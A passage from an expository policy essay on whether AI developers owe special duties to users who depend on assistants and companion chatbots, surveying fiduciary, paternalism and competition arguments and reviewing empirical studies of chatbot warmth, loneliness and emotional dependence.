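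Marks thinks courts can begin this work without new legislation, because they have long recognised fiduciary relationships case by case. Solove likewise stresses that the list of such relationships has never been closed. The Stanford brief relies mainly on agency law, which requires control. But LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* pointed out in the earlier debate that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary, so the bus driver's lawyer would be asking a judge to take a new step. That paper saw Balkin's framework as a guide for legislators.

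The lawyer would also have trouble with one of Marks's three requirements. The bus driver trusts the companion and is vulnerable to it, but it is not obvious what he has delegated. He has confided in it, so Balkin's original duty would apply if the developer used what he told it against him, for instance by timing the app's appeals to the anniversary of his wife's death. But a plea that the app sends to every user at bedtime does not use what he told it.

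Other versions of the loyalty view avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on a delegated task. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), would prohibit companies from designing digital tools that conflict with the best interests of people who trust those companies, to the extent that those people have exposed themselves. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on human-like design. Erickson argues that a company that builds a seemingly attentive and understanding system takes on responsibilities to people who respond to it as if it were so, and should not maximise engagement at the expense of their well-being.

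*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) starts instead from the developer's control over features that affect users. It would let developers consider profit, but not act on it where doing so "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". The word "exclusively" may allow too much. The developer of a companion that begs users to stay could reply that many people enjoy feeling wanted, so the pleas benefit them too. Khan and Pozen complained of fiduciary duties too diluted to deserve the name, and this wording is open to the same complaint. The rebuttable presumptions that Richards and Hartzog suggest would be more useful here. The law could presume that begging a user to stay is disloyal unless the company proves otherwise.

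Erickson wants a fiduciary assistant to behave like an adviser, not a moral authority, so that it could still answer a question about vaping while warning of the risks. Similarly, a loyal companion would not have to send the user to bed. It could keep talking until two in the morning if the user wanted, and perhaps mention the darts match. A duty of loyalty would stop the company from profiting by making it harder for the user to leave.

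### Delegation and dependence as grounds of duty

A traveller who asks an assistant to choose a hotel has delegated a decision, even if she doesn't depend on the assistant. A bus driver may depend on a companion app without delegating any decision to it. Basing the duty on delegation rather than dependence has practical advantages. The traveller's instruction has a date and a scope, and a regulator can compare the hotel she got with the hotels she could have had. To establish the driver's dependence, someone would have to find out how he lived before he installed the app. Delegation also gives companies less reason to avoid vulnerable users, because the duty grows with the authority users give the assistant, not with how badly they need it.

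But a duty that ends with the task does little to protect people whose assistant is withdrawn. A developer that removes a navigation feature because it has run out of money has not steered its blind users towards anything or secretly profited from them. The American Medical Association bases a doctor's duty to give notice before withdrawing from a patient's care on fiduciary responsibility, so a broad duty of loyalty could require developers to end a service in an orderly way. The Stanford proposal contains no such requirement.

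The proposal also draws a doubtful line between action and advice. A tenant who asks an assistant to explain her landlord's letters gets only text, so she appears to fall outside the proposal until she lets the assistant reply to him. Yet she cannot check the explanation, and a human lawyer would owe her loyalty from the first consultation. Marks would ask whether the company had presented the assistant as a legal adviser. That test is better, but it might excuse a company that advertised modestly even if millions of people used its product for legal advice.

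Solove cares more about what the assistant does in people's lives. He agrees with the legal scholar Nita Farahany's criticism that companies offer chatbots that analyse medical records while denying that they act as health authorities. He would regulate AI companies as information fiduciaries, especially in health care and therapy, because he thinks unequal power is at the core of fiduciary law. His position is close to the dependence view, although he still mainly asks companies for loyalty, confidentiality and candour.

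None of these duties reduces the developer's power. In Emerson's terms, a loyal developer keeps its whole advantage over the user but must use it for her benefit. It could book her the best hotel in Chicago and still double its subscription price the next month, which is why Balkin wanted competition law and interoperability as well as loyalty.

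## The view that free choice, competition and ordinary law are enough

Supporters of the third view would keep Balkin's competition policy and drop his fiduciary duties. They accept that some people come to depend on assistants, but deny that a developer therefore owes those people more than any other seller would. Some argue that adults may judge for themselves what helps them, and others that a company has little power over people who can easily leave. The two groups do not always want the same laws.

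### What adults may choose for themselves

The retired bus driver who talks to his companion app late into the night harms nobody but himself. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. Philosophers use "paternalism" to mean interfering with people against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains that Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, but put it on anyone who would object to protecting a child.

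The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's case in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). He warned that adults whom the state treats as children "will come in time to be like children", because people who are not allowed to choose soon lose the power to judge. Critics of AI assistants fear a similar decline from overusing them. Feinberg preferred to read Mill as saying that people are sovereign over their own lives, much as a country is over its territory. On that reading, it would be wrong to take the companion away from the driver even if he slept better afterwards.

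Feinberg allowed one exception. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person himself when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or may step in temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. In Mill's example, a passer-by may stop a man from walking onto a damaged bridge long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. By the same reasoning, the law could require the driver's app to warn him about late-night use, but would then have to leave the decision to him.

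Many users also report benefits. Browning (2026), a retired judge who is mainly worried about companion apps, acknowledges studies in which the apps reduced loneliness and anxiety. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge notes that such relief may matter most to people without access to therapy. If a cautious company turns those people away, they may not find a therapist instead.

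Developers make a similar argument. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, says OpenAI describes its policy internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but would if an adult asked. The next month Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica. He answered the resulting criticism by saying that OpenAI was not the world's elected moral police (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Not The Elected Moral Police Of The World'*). OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, and Altman applies the professional model selectively. He wants conversations with AI to have the same legal protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers, but his statement does not offer users the loyalty that those professionals owe.

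A duty on the developer can be paternalistic towards users even if it restricts only the developer. The Stanford entry gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes. The ban binds only the manufacturer, but its purpose is to protect smokers who may have accepted the risk, and it takes away something they wanted. A duty to make the driver's companion less absorbing would be paternalistic in the same way.

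Most of the proposed duties, other than those to prevent dependence, would not override users' choices. Hardly any user would object to six months' notice before an app closes, or want an assistant to hide a hotel's commission. Mill himself thought that people who encourage others to build their plans on their conduct acquire obligations to them, which is close to Scanlon's view. The argument from choice therefore counts against duties to prevent dependence, but gives little reason to reject duties of continuity or loyalty.

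### What preventing dependence would involve

If the law required the developer to stop the driver from becoming emotionally dependent, it would have to track how long he talked, when and about what, and then decide whether to shorten his conversations or close his account. He might reasonably prefer that the developer not monitor or restrict him.

Trade associations have made this argument against several American bills. NetChoice (2026), which represents online businesses, opposed a Minnesota bill that would make companion apps detect signs of self-harm and suspend the user's access for 72 hours. It argued that continuous monitoring of conversations could deter vulnerable people from seeking support, and that the suspension could remove a tool that was calming someone down. In its June 2026 testimony against a Pennsylvania bill, NetChoice objected that companies would have to collect data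 from every adult to identify the minors. The bill also required a notice at least once an hour, with a three-minute pause.

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg had raised a similar concern about laws against private immorality, arguing that the authorities could enforce them only by looking into people's locked rooms. The comparison is imperfect, because an app's developer usually has access to users' conversations already. Altman said in his statement that automated systems would look for serious misuse of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used it. Companies thus do some of this monitoring without any new duty, though a law could make them do more and act on what they found.

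Other complaints concern drafting. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against a state bill that would prohibit children's companion chatbots from encouraging continued engagement. CalChamber (2026) asked whether this would cover a reply such as "I'm here if you want to keep talking". It also argued that the bill lacked an objective test for severe emotional harm, and that vague rules favour large companies, which can afford more compliance staff. But American courts already have to decide whether distress is severe when people sue over its deliberate infliction. CalChamber suggested that the law should prohibit specific, identifiable conduct, which would allow a rule against a companion saying it gets lonely when the user logs off.

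The CCIA (2025), another trade association, complained that California's companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, could cover tools for tutoring or mock interviews. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* reported that a third association, TechNet, objected that the bill covered general-purpose models. But a definition that excluded those models would miss most of the emotional use that Kirk and colleagues found.

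Legislators can fix bad definitions, but the objection about monitoring would still apply to any duty that a company can meet only by knowing a user's state of mind.

### What ordinary law already covers

American law gives an injured user several possible claims without giving developers a new legal status. In a negligence claim, the user must show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which courts award compensation. Product liability law covers three kinds of defect. If a product departs from its own design, the maker is liable however careful it was. The design itself may also be defective, and many courts decide this by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn of such a risk. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026)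 reports that some scholars would apply the rules on design and warnings to AI companions that foster dependence.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices even if no user sues. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

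The bus driver's lawyer could point to an obvious alternative design, the same companion without the pleas at bedtime. If the driver fell asleep at the wheel the next day and broke his leg, he could claim for a physical injury, although he would have to prove that the app caused it. If he has only lost sleep and stopped playing darts, he probably has no claim. The Commission could act if the company had advertised the app, without evidence, as a proven cure for loneliness. The Commission would have more trouble acting on the companion's remark that it gets lonely, since the driver presumably knows he is talking to a program.

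Ordinary law therefore covers the most serious injuries and outright lies better than it covers a gradual loss of sleep and time with other people. Supporters of this view may think that is about right, since readers can't sue a novelist whose book keeps them up late.

Tech Policy Press' *Intimacy on Autopilot* objects that the Commission acts after the fact, when many harms cannot be undone. But a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to change its design in advance. This holds only if courts will hear the claims, and the industry has tried to limit them. Browning notes that wrongful-death suits against companion companies are pending in several states. In May 2026 testimony, NetChoice attacked a clause in an Illinois bill that would have preserved product liability, and the CCIA (2026) opposed a Maryland bill on product liability for chatbots. In Minnesota, NetChoice said that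 strict liability, which does not depend on fault, is typically reserved for inherently dangerous activities, although American law has long applied it to manufacturing defects too. A legislature that thought ordinary law was enough would want to keep the Illinois clause, even if it rejected the rest of the bill.

The industry also asks legislators to wait for evidence. TechNet (2026) urged California not to amend SB 243, the companion-chatbot statute it had opposed the year before, until there was evidence that "the existing law is insufficient". Waiting to see how a statute works is sensible, but the request is not evidence that ordinary law was adequate before SB 243.

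### Making it easy to leave

Lawmakers could also reduce developers' power, in Emerson's sense, by giving users better alternatives, instead of regulating how developers use that power. Portability would let users take their history, memories and settings to another provider in usable form. Interoperability would let one company's products work with another's.

In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier call for state laws that guarantee "free and frictionless movement from one model to another". In their example, a parent asks ChatGPT how to treat a young daughter's cold and later asks for fun places to visit in Nashville. Because ChatGPT remembers the daughter, it suggests a science centre instead of the bars downtown. A rival without that memory would give a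 worse answer even if its model were better, so the parent's reason to stay grows with every conversation. Skrmetti and Frazier accept that a company may sometimes withhold data, for instance if the transfer would expose the data to an untrustworthy third party.

Such a law would impose a new duty on developers, so this argument does not support leaving the law as it is. But developers could meet the duty without monitoring anyone, because they would owe every user the same export. Users who never left would benefit too, since a company that can easily lose its customers has more reason to treat them well.

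Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, propose giving users more control. People would gather their own records from many services and let an AI agent of their choice use them. The researchers argue that no single company can compile the same information, because it sees only what people do on its own services and would not know, for example, that someone had just moved house.

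They tested the idea with 15 people, who downloaded their data from Amazon, Google and X. In one task, an agent was given a list of products that included 40 decoys and had to pick the ones a participant later bought. With Amazon data alone, at least one real purchase appeared among its top five choices in 86.6% of cases, and adding Google data raised this to 90.0%. In another task, the share of recommended YouTube videos that participants wanted to watch rose from 53.3% to 61.6% when the agent also had their data from other services. These modest gains in a very small trial suggest that records held by the user can be more useful than one platform's, but nobody in the trial moved a chatbot's memory from one company to another.

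Wang and colleagues acknowledge that few people will bother to download and combine their records, and that an AI company that receives all of a person's records could know more about them than any platform did before. They answer that models will increasingly run on people's own devices. Until that is common, the proposal could give one developer power of greater scope, in Lazar's sense, than it has now. Wang and colleagues also observe that platforms have the incentive and the resources to comply only minimally when regulators require portability. If so, Skrmetti and Frazier are probably too relaxed in saying that legislators need not specify the technical means.

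### Where choice and exit are weaker

The argument from choice is less convincing if using an assistant changes what a person wants. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), participants initially preferred people to AI for emotional support. The paper argues that users can end up in emotional conversations during routine tasks without seeking them, and that this may weaken that preference over time. If that happened to the bus driver, his decision to skip darts would be partly a result of using the app.

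People who take up opera come to want more of it, so a changed preference is not always bad. Acquired wants are more troubling when people reject them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who felt they had "turned against the person I want to be". Helping that user to stop would not impose anyone else's values. The Stanford entry uses "weak paternalism" for interfering only with the means people choose, where those means are likely to defeat their own ends. It also describes "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. For example, a developer could turn on a nightly time limit by default and let any adult turn it off, which even a firm believer in free choice would have little reason to oppose.

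Mill's principle does not cover children, and most of its supporters today accept special rules for them. Altman puts safety ahead of freedom for teenagers, and CalChamber supports age-appropriate guardrails. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, opposes outright bans but favours better parental controls. Some adults also need protection. *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that informed consent is meaningless for people with dementia who cannot understand that they are talking to an AI.

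Easy exit would solve the freelance translator's problem, but it would do less for the bus driver. He could move two years of conversations to a rival app and still feel as if he were talking to a stranger. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the potentially harmful traits of companions, and a transcript would be little comfort to someone grieving for a companion. An office worker who can no longer draft a letter herself could switch assistants in an afternoon, but she would be no better at writing. Competition would protect her from one developer's price rise, but she would still need an assistant.

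Supporters can answer that few users are in such a position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users, and it doesn't include people who have lost a skill or have no other source of help. The low rate is a good reason not to interrupt everyone once an hour, but it is a weak argument against a rule that would barely inconvenience other users, such as a ban on companions that plead with people to stay.

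Legislators could also limit new rules to minors and deception. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would prohibit undisclosed promotional content in emotional or personal conversations with chatbots. A companion that recommended a sponsor's sleeping pills to the driver would then have to tell him about the sponsorship. Mill could accept this rule because it would leave the driver free to choose and help him choose well. But the privacy group EPIC argues in *Maryland H.B. 952 Companion Chatbots* that chatbots harm people of all ages, and some of those harms involve no deception. Neither kind of rule would help a visually impaired user whose navigation app closed overnight if the company had been honest about its terms.

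The three views would require different things of developers, and different evidence would count against each.

| View | What grounds the duty | What it requires | Most damaging finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence creates duties | The user's need and the developer's control, often with expectations that the developer encouraged | Avoid fostering emotional dependence, and limit the harm when a service changes or ends | People who lose an assistant usually replace it or recover quickly |
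| Developers owe loyalty | The user's trust in an adviser or agent whose work they cannot easily check | Put the user's interests first within the task, and disclose or avoid conflicts of interest | Users usually notice self-serving advice and reject it |
| Choice, competition and ordinary law are enough | The same grounds as for any seller, such as contract, negligence and honesty | Sell reasonably safe products, tell the truth, keep contracts and, on some versions, let users take their data elsewhere | Ordinary use often leaves adults dependent in ways they did not want and cannot easily undo |

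## Do companion chatbots make people dependent, or attract people who are lonely?

The case for leaving adults to choose is weakest if ordinary use makes them dependent against their own wishes. Surveys alone cannot show whether it does. Suppose researchers find that people who talk to a companion app every night are lonelier than people who don't. The retired bus driver may have been lonely first and installed the app for company. The app may instead have made him lonelier by keeping him from his darts match, or his loneliness and his use of the app may each have increased the other. His wife's death could also have caused both, in which case deleting the app would do little for him.

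Lonely people seem to seek out companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found signs in conversations and app reviews that people use companions to relieve loneliness. It also cites a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student. Some of the difference in loneliness between users and non-users therefore probably exists before people start using companions.

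Researchers who follow the same people over time can see which change came first, though something else may have caused both. Random assignment gives stronger evidence because the groups differ at the outset only by chance, but it supports conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If they randomly give half the participants a chatbot that speaks and the other half one that types, they can compare speech with text. If participants then choose how long to chat each day, a comparison of light and heavy users is open to the same doubts as a survey.

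Studies need to measure loneliness and emotional dependence separately. Someone who makes a close friend may become less lonely but more dependent, and the same could happen to someone who uses a chatbot.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than 3 million conversations. It concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. To protect privacy, only a language model read the transcripts, labelling them for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or using pet names. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day.

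The researchers also received 4,076 answers to a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. In the transcripts of roughly 6,000 power users, most people hardly ever showed a given sign of emotional use. The most emotional tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

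An average across all users would therefore hide the people this debate is mostly about. But the researchers knew very little about those people's lives, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else, such as a divorce, had drawn them in. Another weakness is that people chose whether to answer the survey.

### A trial of voice, text and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an experiment by the same collaboration. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and separately to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups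 of about 109 people each.

At equal amounts of daily use, people assigned either humanlike voice ended the month less emotionally dependent than people assigned to type. The regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics (−0.06), though slightly lonelier (0.03).

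These differences are small, and the text chatbot may have used the warmest language of the three. An automated classifier labeled 47% of its messages empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Participants also revealed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because nobody nearby could overhear.

People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4 minutes. If an attractive voice creates dependence by keeping people talking, a comparison "at equal amounts of daily use" leaves out that part of its effect. A developer deciding which version to release would also want to know how dependent each group became without adjusting for daily use.

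Participants in the trial who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and reported more compulsive use. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so participants who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. Those who had used companion apps before the trial also tended to finish it more dependent, which suggests that some were already prone to dependence.

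The trial had no group that went without AI. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

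Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth directly. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces its next word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and self-revealing, the other formal and distant. From these they trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, which they added to the activations at one layer:

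steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes the replies warmer, a negative λ makes them cooler, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The method gives finer control than a written instruction, and a user cannot undo it by asking the model to talk like a close friend. However, it did not change warmth alone. At settings somewhat beyond those in the trial, the warmest model gave far more sycophantic answers than the coolest, so part of the effect of "warmth" may come from the model agreeing with the user.

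The researchers assigned each of the 2,028 British adults in the main trial one of five settings, from −1 to +1. They also randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

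Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, and wanting, their drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer much enjoys.

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to find the cool models more engaging. The gap in attachment grew instead. Each Friday participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with warm models, and over the month it rose with both kinds of model, but more steeply with warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants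 were about to lose access.

People who used warm models also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was also faster with warm models. Novelty wears off in good friendships too, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide differences between individuals, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

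They then calculated a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Kirk and colleagues report that one extra person develops the dependency pattern for about every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cool one. This figure counts only the extra cases, not everyone who becomes dependent. Suppose that 210 of every 1,000 people with a cool model develop the pattern, and 253 of every 1,000 with a warm one. The difference is 43 in 1,000, or about one in 23. In this example, about one in four people with a warm model shows the pattern, but most of them would have shown it with a cool model too.

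There was also one additional case for every 23 people who had emotional conversations rather than political ones. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, there was one additional case for every 11 people, or about nine in every hundred, compared with people who had neither. This combination is the closest to a companion app.

The estimate for warmth alone is imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.025, equivalent to 0.05 in the more common two-sided test. The true difference could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for the combination is stronger (p = 0.002). The word "harm" may also mislead, because a participant could be placed in the dependency group for a slight drop in enjoyment and a slight rise in sadness, neither of which is an illness.

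Kirk and colleagues separately used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being. Using a warm model rather than a cool one for a month made no detectable difference on these measures. People felt somewhat better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this benefit faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters finished with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

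That last difference does not necessarily mean that emotional conversations were harmful. Compared with people who had only one session, those who talked about policy for a month had better emotional health, while those who talked about their feelings had about the same. Emotional conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent on something better for them. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

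The same caution applies to a behavioural test at the end of the study. Participants could finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. After a month, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. The test is a useful check on the questionnaires because staying took up participants' own time.

### Moderate warmth and the role of memory

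Attachment peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of about 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that claims a rich emotional life. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, not far below the peak. Developers could therefore increase attachment without building a product that looks like a companion app.

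A very cold assistant also has drawbacks. Of the participants who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% at the other settings. In Fang and colleagues' trial, long daily use of the neutral voice was associated with less social contact and more compulsive use than long daily use of text. Neither result supports making assistants as impersonal as possible.

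Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, and those whose model did thought it seemed slightly more like a friend and more conscious. But memory did not make the model more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on psychosocial health. Warm models gave people the impression of being remembered even when the models had no memory.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that regulators limit how much assistants remember from earlier emotional conversations, arguing that memory speeds up attachment. The evidence for such a limit is weak after a month of use. A user with two years of shared history might value the assistant's memory much more, but no trial has run for that long.

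### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of a companion product. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They measured well-being with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

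Use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second, after the researchers controlled for people's earlier well-being and their use in the second survey. They did find an indirect link, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42), and people who used them intensively in the second survey had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). If the link is causal, multiplying these coefficients implies that someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because the habit had persisted. The corresponding figures for companionship and confiding were −0.02.

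Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users in the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect effects of chatbot use on well-being through time spent with others were also about −0.02.

The main difficulty is that the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Suppose the bus driver became depressed in the eleventh month, stopped going to darts and began talking to his companion until two in the morning. His answers would fit the displacement theory, although the depression came first. Knowing that he was in good spirits a year earlier would not reveal the mistake. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need at least three surveys, to measure chatbot use first, then time with other people,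 and then well-being.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two surveys cannot capture influence in both directions. They replaced later use with simulated values partway between use in the first and second surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as these values approached use in the first survey. This may be because recent use matters more than use a year earlier, or because unhappy people use chatbots more.

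The sample had also changed. About 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People who used chatbots intensively at the start and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

About a quarter of those who returned (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether. Intensive users were the least likely to have stopped. In the first survey, participants on average agreed somewhat that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, but many people feel the same way about a television series.

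### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues provide the best evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. In experiments, they compared talking to a companion with talking to another person, watching YouTube videos and doing nothing. In a single session, the companion reduced loneliness about as much as a person did and more than the videos did. In a week-long experiment with a control group, it consistently reduced loneliness. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, and people expected the companion to help less than it did.

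This result is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' failure to find a health benefit. De Freitas and colleagues measured feelings before and after conversations over at most a week, while the British trial measured whether people were better off after a month. The comparisons also differed. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm models with cool ones, so they would have found no difference if both had helped equally.

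The person in the single-session experiment was a stranger, which sets a fairly low standard for comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which people texted every day with either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Texting with a peer reduced loneliness more. However, the paired peers had first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. For someone with no peer to text, the relevant comparison may be between using a chatbot and doing nothing.

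Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study felt less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, but most had used the assistants for work, and probably few of them lost a source of comfort. A companion that consoles a widower could easily have the opposite effect on loneliness from an assistant that saves an accountant from asking a colleague about a spreadsheet.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year to test whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less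 connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the path from loneliness to chatbots is the intuitive one. It also appears with the more stable measure. The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier comes from the single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Their study most clearly supports the idea that the bus driver's loneliness came first, but it leaves open whether the app has added to it.

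### Drifting into emotional use

Some people come to confide in an AI without having looked for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* discusses this kind of case. For example, a worker might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who caused it, get a sympathetic reply, and return the next evening to complain about something else.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues' trial, in which 981 people said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations change what people say they prefer.

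The result for the group assigned personal topics is weaker evidence that people drift toward AI, because the researchers told them to discuss personal matters every day. People who chose their own topics provide a better test. Their preference for a person fell by 5.4% and their preference for AI rose by 9.5%, so some drift occurs without instructions. However, the people assigned personal topics finished the trial slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. Apparently they learned that an AI could be useful to confide in without coming to need it.

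Usage records suggest that most people's chatbot use does not become much more emotional over time. Phang and colleagues followed power users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, and for most of them the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell. A small group's conversations became steadily more emotional. Users changed more on Character.AI, where role-play and companionship are common from the start. Of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second.

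Intensive use at the start also predicted more companionship use later, even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for how much companionship people had initially wanted. Developers therefore cannot assume that only people who arrive looking for a friend will become attached.

### How large the effect is, and for whom

For most adults, a month of short daily conversations has a small effect. Making the chatbot warm raises sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100 and leads about four more people per hundred to develop the dependency pattern, in which they come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. There is no measurable change in health. Over a year, the estimated effects on well-being are a few hundredths of a standard deviation and may not be causal. But if a million people used a warm assistant instead of a cool one, and the trial's estimate held for them, about 43,000 more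 would develop the dependency pattern.

The people most at risk are probably heavy users, people already attached to a companion, and people with few others to turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. This evidence is mostly correlational. Trials provide the least evidence about vulnerable people because researchers can hardly assign them to months of heavy use. Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recruited only adults, so their results are not evidence that companions are safe for teenagers.

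Even clear signs of dependence do not always come with visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. They found behaviour associated with compulsive or exclusive reliance in 63% of the conversations, but evidence of harm to the user or their relationships in only 10.5%. Transcripts do not show every problem in a person's life, and people with the worst experiences may not donate theirs. Still, a law that treated every sign of reliance as an injury would cover many people who were doing fine.

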